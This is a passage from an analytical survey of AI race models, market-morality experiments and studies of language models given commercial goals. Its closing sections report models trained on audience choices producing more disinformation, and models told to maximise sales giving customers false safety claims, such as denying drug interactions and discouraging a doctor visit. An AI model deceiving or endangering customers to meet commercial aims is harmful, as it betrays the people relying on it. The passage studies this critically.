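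Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size of this kind in a richer model. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between safety and speed as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above the critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

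In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra computing power can lower the risk because developers put some of it into safety. A government that restricted chips could therefore make a race between two or three firms more dangerous. As Dziuda describes it, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors propose limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A drawback is that having fewer firms usually leads to higher prices and concentrated power.

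*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives exact formulas for a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability $s$. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams. When $\mu$ is high, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

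Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. All choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and beating a rival is worth $se$ to it. But it also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

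$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac1n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if that fraction exceeds 1. Once safety is below its maximum, doubling the number of teams halves it.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $e=1$ and $\mu=2$, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
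|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With $e=0.5$ and $\mu=6$, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

### What developers know about each other

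The table also shows that the race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more. When capabilities are public, the leading team keeps a safety level of $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the runner-up, or full safety if the lead is at least $e$. A leading team with a rival just behind it therefore drops almost all its precautions. Taken at face value, this result favors keeping capabilities secret.

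Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace the result to the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. They add a measure of *decisiveness*, or how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When capabilities are published, developers who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut corners on safety. The second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In less decisive ones, public information is often safer than private.

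The decisiveness of speed matters at least as much in the two-firm game. If a fast firm beat a careful one only 60% of the time instead of 80%, it would expect at most $0.6\times0.8\times100=48$, less than the 50 it would get by staying careful. It would then have no incentive to race, even if $L$ were zero.

Emery and his colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the riskier the race becomes, because losers tend to be weaker teams that have taken fewer precautions, and because each developer is tempted to rely on the other's safety work.

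Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give another reason to prefer openness. In their model, two firms can agree to hold back, with each threatening to race if the other cheats. If companies keep new models secret before release, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, the agreement survives only if the period of secrecy is short enough.

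### When a rule against racing helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when regulators should slow a race down. In their model, developers must complete $W$ steps to win a prize $B$, and they share a smaller benefit $b$ at each step. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and work $s$ times as fast, but with probability $p_r$ they suffer a setback and lose everything. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more, so a practice can spread through the population, much as in Alchian's account of firms.

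When the prize is close and large, it outweighs everything else. If everyone is unsafe, they finish $s$ times as fast and keep their winnings with probability $1-p_r$, so as a group they do better being safe only if $s(1-p_r)<1$. But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and that makes unsafe work spread more easily than its average payoff would suggest. It spreads as long as $3s(1-p_r)>1$. For developers who gain 50% in speed by cutting corners, the two conditions divide the cases as follows:

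- If the risk of a setback is below 33%, unsafe work spreads and leaves developers better off on average.
- Between 33% and 78%, developers would all do better being safe, but unsafe work spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, safe work spreads without any rule.

Han and his colleagues conclude that a safety rule is needed only in the middle range and that below it a rule would do harm by delaying useful technology. However, they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. They test what happens when a setback also affects other developers, but they leave out effects on anyone outside the race, so a rule that lowers welfare in the model could still protect the public.

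If the prize is far off, income from each step matters more, and safe developers do well. The middle range then has the opposite problem. Developers there are more careful than is good for their average payoff, so the best policy in the model is to *encourage* risk. In both cases, adding teams widens the range where developers' choices conflict with their common interest. When the prize is close, a larger group is more likely to contain one unsafe team, and that team wins. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), finds that the result also depends on which developers influence which others.

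### Can one developer slow the race?

In the two-firm game, a convincing commitment by one firm to be careful, made before the other chooses, helps only if the rival already fears catastrophe enough. At $L=300$ the commitment works, because the rival expects 50 if it is careful too and only 16 if it races. At $L=50$ the rival expects 56 from racing, so it races, and the careful firm is left with 12.

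Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm's credible commitment to go slowly can lead its rivals to slow down, and that this can make every firm better off. This may be why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions to compete, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is less optimistic about promises by a single company. In this model, three developers race from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it outperforms human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power they use for research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1%. If only one developer slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry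 gets only part of the benefit.

Gan attributes racing to two causes. Developers compete for commercial leadership, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Removing the competition for leadership first would eliminate more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the other cause would eliminate less, and the average over the two orders is 65%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

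These figures are only illustrations. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that developers choose the racing speed already assumed, so the model can't show that the contest is that strong. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%.

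### The case against an inevitable race

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accept that competition can weaken safety but doubt that it has to. They list five things that make cooperation easier: trust that others will cooperate, large gains if everyone does, small losses for a developer that cooperates when others don't, small gains for one that doesn't cooperate when others do, and large losses if nobody cooperates.

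In the two-firm game, if a catastrophe would cause a loss of $L=100$, a firm should be careful only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will be. At $L=300$, being 19% sure is enough. Developers who agree that a catastrophe would be very bad therefore need much less trust in each other. Companies also compete repeatedly, so one that cheats today can expect retaliation later.

Askell and her co-authors ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't abandon safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already penalise drug companies for much of the harm they cause. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI, since buyers and regulators find it hard to judge how safe a system is. An industry can also police itself, but two American examples suggest that it needs government support. The nuclear industry's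 inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with penalties.

Most race models assume that safety slows a developer down, but this is often wrong for everyday failures, because a system that makes fewer mistakes is a better product. In Tsoy's model, competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* likewise predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable investment against many kinds of accident, but argues that AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes. Customers can't reward a developer for preventing a disaster that none of them has seen, so the commercial case for safety is weakest for catastrophes, which are the harm that race models are about.

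Safety may also change in steps rather than gradually. In Armstrong's model, teams can give up a little safety for a slightly better chance of winning, and their rivals can do the same until little safety is left. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no risk of disaster until a firm's capability passes a threshold, where the risk can jump. Safety research raises that threshold. If the jump is large enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. A pass-or-fail licensing test could create a similar step by law, since a developer that fell just short could not sell its system.

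### Does the winner take everything?

In the two-firm game, the loser gets nothing. In a variant, the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, unless a catastrophe destroys both shares. A firm that goes fast against a careful rival then expects $46.4-0.16L$, which is less than the 50 it would expect from being careful, even if $L$ is zero. Both firms being careful is therefore an equilibrium, while racing is an equilibrium only when $L$ is below 60.

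Shrinking the prize has a smaller effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong's model by having developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit. In the two-firm game, promising to give away half the prize would halve every threshold, so going fast would be dominant only below 43.75. But going fast would still be dominant for a firm with nothing to lose in a catastrophe.

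Armstrong's results depend most heavily on there being a single winner, as do Han's when the prize is near. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can also race when there is no single winner. Their two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profit grows as its own AI improves and falls as its rival's does. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and $g$ the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest development speed. When both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, the growth of their profits rises by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If the risk of disaster, suitably averaged, is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, permanent restraint is not an equilibrium of the kind they study. If the risk is above $(1-g)\alpha$, restraint is an equilibrium and full-speed racing isn't. Between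 these limits, either restraint or racing can occur, as in the two-firm game. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

The AI market of 2026 doesn't look like a contest with one winner. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes companies pursuing business, consumer and government customers as well as internal uses, and finds that demand for safety and security differs between these markets. A paper from Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that the global industry may fragment further and become harder for one or two companies to dominate. Askell and her co-authors had already noted that AI development may have no finish line, and that later entrants often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes.

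Developers act on the prize they expect, which may differ from what the current market offers. If AI systems came to do most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and the runner-up's share might shrink to almost nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that we should assume the heads of leading AI companies believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will decide humanity's fate. That belief would give them a reason to race now, even if it turned out to be wrong.

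## Experiments with people: does competition change moral choices?

Experimenters can put people into a market or a race and watch what they choose, whereas a game theorist decides in advance how much each developer in a model cares about harm. Participants are usually anonymous and nobody can sue them, so the liability share $s$ is close to zero. Most of these experiments therefore measure $m$, the profit that someone will give up to behave decently. Shleifer expects competition to lower $m$, while Dewatripont and Tirole expect it to make little difference unless a firm is near break-even.

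### A mouse or ten euros

The best-known experiment of this kind, by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, appeared in *Science* in 2013. They told participants in Bonn that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care" (translation quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men*, 2013). After watching a video of mice suffocating in gas, a participant could save the mouse or take €10 and let it die. Laboratories had no further use for the mice and would have killed them, but Falk and Szech bought every mouse that a participant saved.

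According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 124 people made this choice alone, and 46% of them took the money. Another 72 bargained in pairs of one buyer and one seller. If a pair agreed on how to split €20, they kept the money and the mouse died. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72%) accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the share was 76%, and competition also lowered the price of a mouse's life. When Falk and Szech used ordinary consumer goods instead of mice, the market made little difference.

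The falling price doesn't by itself show that anyone's values changed. A seller who would have accepted €4 all along may ask for €8 until a rival undercuts them.

Luetge and Rusch (2013), in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, objected that the moral effects of a real market depend mostly on the rules around it, and that Falk and Szech had not shown which alternative to markets would do better. Falk and Szech replied that they were studying harm to third parties, not attacking market economies. They suggested three reasons why markets might make people more willing to cause such harm. Traders see others trading and can take it as normal. A buyer and a seller can share the guilt. And in a large market, each trader can think that someone else would make the trade anyway.

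### The market or the repetition?

Falk and Szech's comparison was flawed because people who chose alone made one decision, while those who bargained played ten rounds. Sellers counted as accepting €10 or less if they did so in any round.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences by running four versions with 604 students in Zurich, of whom 404 made decisions. Participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs, or they could forgo it and have the experimenters donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In a separate group of 62, all but one expected others to judge taking the money inappropriate. The table gives the share of people who accepted 10 francs or less at least once:

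| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But when the number of rounds is the same, the market makes no statistically significant difference. With about 100 people in each cell, the margin of error on these comparisons is 12 to 14 percentage points, so markets could still have a modest effect. An effect as large as the 26 points that Falk and Szech found is very unlikely.

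Part of the effect of repetition comes from counting each person's lowest price. Someone with a 10% chance of giving in on any one round has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the share was 57% both alone and in the market, still well above 41%. People did not get steadily worse over the rounds. Of the 98 who chose alone ten times, 41 never changed their price, and they behaved like the people who chose only once. The other 57 moved their price up and down. Of these, 42% would have accepted 10 francs or less in their most generous round, and 89% in their least generous. One possible explanation is moral licensing, in which people treat a good deed in one round as permission for a selfish one in another.

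Repeated choices complicate the design of an experiment, and they also matter in real companies. Ash's manager can reconsider the drivers' breaks every month, and if the software keeps its setting, giving in once is enough to switch them off for good. But a monopolist's manager would have just as many chances to give in, so this is not an effect of competition.

### "Someone else would do it"

In both of these experiments, a trader in a pair could save the mouse or the donation by refusing to deal. Refusing achieves much less in most real markets, because the customer buys from someone else. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) recreated this condition in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. Five buyers and five sellers traded an imaginary good, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The first trades earned the buyer and seller several euros between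 them, but the last ones earned them as little as €0.20.

In one version, each person could trade only one unit, so anyone who abstained reduced the total number traded. In another, each person could trade up to three units and a single trader could serve the whole market, so abstaining might not reduce the total. The experimenters also had a control group make individual choices repeatedly, to separate the effect of the market from the effect of repetition.

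The two restricted markets partly weakened moral behaviour, which conflicts somewhat with the Zurich result. In the unrestricted market, people traded as if the donations didn't matter, and 83% of participants tried to make trades that brought tiny gains and cancelled a much larger donation, compared with 16% under the one-unit limit and 32% under the three-unit limit.

Two mechanisms could explain this. One is market selection, in which a few unscrupulous traders take over the business that others refuse. The other is that people excuse their own trading by reasoning that someone else would trade anyway. To tell these apart, Ziegler and colleagues formed some markets entirely from people with moderate scruples, so that there were few extreme traders to take over. Trade was just as heavy. They also showed some traders figures from an earlier session with many active traders, and showed others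 figures from a session with few. Traders who expected more competition for the same deal were more active. Selection could have little further effect because almost everyone was already trading.

Participants still considered the trades about as inappropriate in the unrestricted market as in the others, but they stopped acting on that judgment. Evidence on the excuse is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir in which people did not use it when a social norm clearly condemned the selfish choice.

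In Shleifer's argument, $m$ falls because competition makes owners poorer. In this experiment, the possible gains from each trade were the same with and without the three-unit limit, yet $m$ fell almost to zero. Shleifer's critics Dewatripont and Tirole assume that a supplier cares about the harm from each unit it sells. But a supplier who believes that a rival would have sold the unit anyway may not count that harm, in which case the cancellation they derive no longer protects the careful firm.

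### One question, 45 experiments

These experiments use different goods, harms and rules, and they give different answers. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues examined how much the design matters. They asked research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of the designs at the same time and randomly assigned 18,123 people to them, about 400 to each. In 23 designs the moral choice was about cheating or deception, in nine about donations and in nine about generosity to another participant. Each design had one version with competition and one without. The organisers had *preregistered* the project, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

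On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. Huber and colleagues' pooled estimate was a Cohen's $d$ of $-0.086$ (95% confidence interval $-0.144$ to $-0.027$), where $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If half of the people without competition met some standard of decency, an effect of this size would mean that about 47% met it with competition. The gap between 46% and 72% that Falk and Szech found is equivalent to a $d$ of roughly 0.6, which is seven times as large.

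The designs disagreed by more than chance can explain. Seven showed at least suggestive evidence that competition harms moral behaviour, two that it improves it, and the other 36 showed neither. After removing the part due to sampling error, Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between

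$$-0.086-1.96\times0.169\approx-0.42\quad\text{and}\quad-0.086+1.96\times0.169\approx+0.25,$$

and in about 30% of designs competition really does make people behave better.

Because of this spread, the result of a single experiment is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The interval accounts only for the chance of drawing unusual participants. Including the chance of picking an unusual design makes it nearly twice as wide for a typical experiment in this set. The pooled average also depends on the mix of designs, so a project with fewer cheating games and more donation games might have produced a different one.

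Differences in design quality explained almost none of the variation in results. The teams had rated each other's designs beforehand, and only the lower-rated half showed suggestive evidence of a harmful effect. "Competition" evidently covers several different treatments, so anyone making a claim about it needs to specify who competes, for what, and what the loser can still do.

### A race for two pounds

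Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, based a game on the kind of race that Han and his colleagues had modelled. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing one rival. In every round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

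Unsafe choices put only the player's own winnings at risk. The chance that a winner lost everything was the share of rounds they had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. People chose the unsafe option often at every level:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices (from round 2) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered only one comparison of risk levels, between 60% and 90%, and it showed no difference ($d=-0.03$). They also preregistered the hypothesis that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose unsafe development, but the data did not support it.

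The rules may explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. A small amount of unsafe play was very profitable against a careful rival at every risk level. In a nine-round game, two players who are always safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one plays a single unsafe round, that player wins outright and has 110.4 units before any setback. Even with the 90% maximum, the chance of a setback is only 10%, so the expected payoff is about 99 units.

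People played less safely when the maximum risk was 10% ($d$ of 0.34 and 0.32 against the other two versions), but Fernández Domingos and Han added that version after seeing the first results and collected its data months later. South Africans made up 69% of its participants, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Participants were not randomly assigned to risk levels, and the difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other traits.

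The finding in the title, about falling behind, comes from exploratory analysis and is fragile. In one statistical model, after a round in which both players chose safely, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice ($p=0.048$). In a similar model that left out the player's first move, this association was not significant. After a player's own unsafe choice, a lead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe play.

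The link with the rival's last move looks stronger. Among players who had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. However, paired players may behave alike for reasons other than imitation, such as how the first rounds went. In the preregistered analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the odds ratio fell to 1.3, and neither the rival's move nor the race position was significant at the 5% level.

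The experiment also had no version without a rival, so it can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. Unsafe development paid more in every round, so a player alone might have chosen it too. The players risked only their own money, whereas skipping a safeguard that protects a cyclist puts someone else at risk.

### Will buyers pay for human work?

Buyers can also protect a value by paying for it. In an experiment reported in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015), products that harmed a third party did not drive out fair ones. Swiss buyers chose the fair product about 14 percentage points less often in the market than when choosing alone, though this gap was not significant in every analysis.

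In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether buyers would do the same for human work. Their three preregistered studies had 1,025 American participants. In these studies, 296 amateurs and 180 creative professionals designed small computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. Another AI model designed games on its own by sending the same agent a single message. Buyers then stated the most they would pay to play a new game for a minute instead of a plain one. They paid real money under a rule that gave them no reason to misstate the amount.

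In the first study, buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. In the third study, a separate group of buyers rated the professionals' games above the amateurs' but below the AI's, and also offered less for them than for the AI's. Knowing who had designed a game barely changed the AI's lead, which across all the studies was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did ($p=0.79$). The margin of error on that change is about 6 cents, so buyers may have slightly preferred human designers, but not enough to reverse the ranking.

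The amateur designers had expected to win by 9 cents and the professionals by 17 cents. As in Alchian's account, these beliefs did not affect whose games sold.

The experiment didn't test whether human designers would survive in such a market, because nobody could go out of business. Designers also couldn't compete by charging less. Most enjoyed the work, and people may accept lower pay for a job they enjoy, as many musicians do. The human designers also had an AI write their code, so the games labeled as human-designed weren't fully handmade. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that buyers might care more about a designer they know. Their evidence suggests that buyers' preferences alone won't keep human designers in work when the product is brief, anonymous entertainment.

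### From participants to firms

Companies differ from the participants in these experiments in ways that could make them behave better or worse. Two things that restrain companies are the risk of lawsuits over some harms and the risk of losing future customers. Most of the experiments remove both risks by design, so they probably exaggerate how badly companies behave where courts work and customers can see the harm. They are a better guide to how companies behave when no one can trace the harm.

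Shareholders may make moral choices worse. If two bargainers can share the guilt for a mouse's death, a company can spread it over a board, several departments and thousands of investors. An investor who sells shares in protest also knows that someone else will buy them. But a firm can write a rule and make its staff follow it. Many of the people in Zurich who chose alone ten times might have behaved better if they could have committed in advance to their most generous choice.

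Small stakes are a less serious weakness than they seem, because the harm was small too. The important measure is how much harm people accept per euro gained, which was high in the unrestricted market. But nobody knows whether someone who would give up €10 to save a mouse would give up a €100,000 bonus for a safety test. Executives are also not a random sample of the public. Companies may promote people who meet their targets, and over years this could select for weaker scruples, an effect that an hour in a laboratory can't reproduce.

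The finding most likely to carry over from the experiments is that people excuse a choice by saying someone else would do it anyway, because an outsider can check whether a competitor could take the work. If the carrier Ash turns down a delivery round that would leave no time for breaks, its competitor Birch can take it the same afternoon, and Ash's manager knows this. A carrier with the only refrigerated vans in the city can't use that excuse for refrigerated deliveries, because no one else there could make them.

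## Experiments with AI systems given commercial goals

When a company uses a language model to make sales pitches or handle complaints, a manager who would be ashamed to lie to customers no longer has to talk to them. Whether the model lies to them depends partly on how developers trained it and partly on the company's instructions. Researchers have varied both, and have also put AI systems in charge of small simulated businesses to see how they treated customers and rivals.

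### Training a model on what an audience chooses

Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University varied the training in *Moloch's Bargain*, first released in October 2025. They used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social-media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

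In the sales task, the training works as follows:

1. The model reads a product description and writes two pitches, each after some written reasoning.
2. Twenty simulated customers read both pitches, comment on them and pick one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays all twenty, using a short biography for each. One example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. El and Zou keep the pitch that the majority preferred and throw the other away.
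4. They retrain the model so that it becomes more likely to write the winning pitches. In a second version, they also train it to predict the customers' comments.

Let $a$ be the product description, $m_1$ and $m_2$ the two pitches, $m_y$ the winner and $t_i$ the comment of customer $i$. If $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, training minimises

$$-\operatorname{E}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(m_y\mid a)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi_\theta(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2)\Big],$$

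with $\lambda=0$ in the first version and $\lambda=1$ in the second. Truth does not appear in this expression. The models' instructions did tell them to stay truthful, but the simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check them against the product description. Accuracy was an unobserved quality.

El and Zou then tested each retrained model against its original on new material and had another model, GPT-4o, compare every message with its source. One retrained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

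### Large percentages of small numbers

In the abstract published by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *Moloch's Bargain* reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% increase in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means that simulated customers chose the retrained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. They had to choose one of the two, so total sales couldn't rise. The harms are relative changes, often from a low base. This table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with customers' comments:

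| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism (elections) | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Harmful encouragement (posts) | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation (posts) | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks the original and retrained models had exactly the same rate. The 188.6% rise is better supported, since it is an increase from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024 and all three checks gave nearly the same result.

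Two of the headline pairs also mix results from different models or training methods. The 6.3-point gain in sales comes from a version of Llama whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the version with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. In the election pair, the vote figure comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%, so the election result is slightly worse when both figures come from Llama.

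GPT-4o's judgments agreed with human labels on 16 to 18 of 20 sample messages for each kind of harm. But each sample had only ten harmless messages, too few to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags 1 or 2% of such messages. A false-alarm rate of that size would be as large as several of the base rates. Populism is also an odd harm to include, since some voters want it from a candidate. El and Zou count it because they think it oversimplifies issues, divides people and erodes trust in institutions.

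Harm didn't always rise with success. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Qwen's first retrained version hardly outsold the original, but its misrepresentation rose by more than half.

The clearest exceptions came when El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience of simulated people, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, but without a life story. The retrained models gained more votes than before, 5.4 points on average instead of 3.6, and disinformation did not rise on average. Harm fell in 7 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, compared with 2 of 20 before, but misrepresentation and populism still rose on average. Changing only the audience removed some of the harms, which fits the view that buyers help decide what competition rewards.

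### A rival or only an audience?

Both pitches in a training round come from the same model, so training involves no rival. A monopolist could use the same procedure by testing two drafts of every advertisement and keeping the more persuasive one. The retrained model is compared with an opponent only in the final test, after training has changed its behaviour. The experiment therefore measures the effect of optimising for an audience. Competition would add to the harm if it made sellers optimise harder, as when Ash keeps tuning its routing software to keep up with Birch, but El and Zou did not vary the amount of competition. A direct test would keep the training the same and change the customer's options, for example by letting some customers choose between two sellers and others between one seller and keeping their money.

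Another useful comparison would be a model retrained on pitches picked at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral market for a similar reason, to separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting. The random comparison matters here because copying the winners can't fully explain the largest result. If 1.66% of Qwen's drafts contained disinformation and every false draft beat its truthful partner, false posts would make up at most 3.3% of the winners, but Qwen's two retrained versions reached 4.0% and 4.8%. Either the model learned something more general from the winners, such as a habit of adding vivid details, or retraining itself caused some of the increase.

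El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. In 925 comparisons between the original Llama and a retrained version, participants preferred the retrained one 520 times (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini approximated people's first reactions well. But the participants weren't buying anything, so they never found out whether a product matched its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users know things from outside the conversation and may punish invented claims.

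When the researchers tried to retrain GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's safeguards rejected the election material. The researchers found no comparable restriction on sales or social media material, although American law already prohibits deceptive selling.

### Telling a model to sell

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, left the models' training alone and changed their instructions. They wrote 32 situations in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. In each, the model had a catalogue in which the products with the highest profit margins were also the most likely to hurt the customer. The instructions came in five strengths:

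- The weakest described a neutral assistant with no commercial aim.
- The next asked the model to help customers find suitable products.
- At the middle level, it had to recommend products that met sales targets.
- The fourth told it to maximise revenue and treat premium products as always appropriate.
- The strongest made revenue the only measure of success and banned any warning that might make a customer hesitate.

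The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer and steered the conversation towards risky situations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1, where the model being tested protected the customer, to 10, where it fully complied with harmful instructions. Petrova and Burden call a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. The average score was 1.08 with neutral instructions. They report a 504% rise under the strongest instructions, which implies an average of about 6.5.

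| Model | Catastrophic failures, all situations | Healthcare only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% |

Petrova and Burden label these rates as results for the strongest instructions. But testing eight models in 32 situations gives only 256 conversations at that level, and Petrova and Burden count more than 350 failures, so the rates probably combine results from several levels of instruction. The differences between models are too large for this to matter much. The same instruction to sell led to harm in about two fifths of Grok's conversations and none of Claude Opus 4.5's.

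When a customer on blood thinners asked whether a supplement was safe, Grok 4.1 falsely replied that "there are no known interactions" and discouraged the customer from asking a doctor. Gemini 3 Pro told a diabetic that a high-sugar supplement was "perfectly safe for your condition".

The title refers to a comparison across levels of danger, for which Petrova and Burden rated each situation's possible consequences from minor to critical. No model became significantly more careful as the danger grew, and five became less careful, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.48. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the failure rates, because the dangerous situations may have been harder for other reasons, such as needing medical knowledge. Each of the 32 situations appears five times in a model's data, which makes the correlations look more certain than they are.

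Favouritism by the judge is unlikely to explain the ranking, even though Claude Opus 4.5 was judging itself. Human annotators scored 100 of the conversations, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the judge's. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro judged a related set of 450 conversations and also rated the Claude models higher than the others, by similar margins.

### Obeying an order or finding a way

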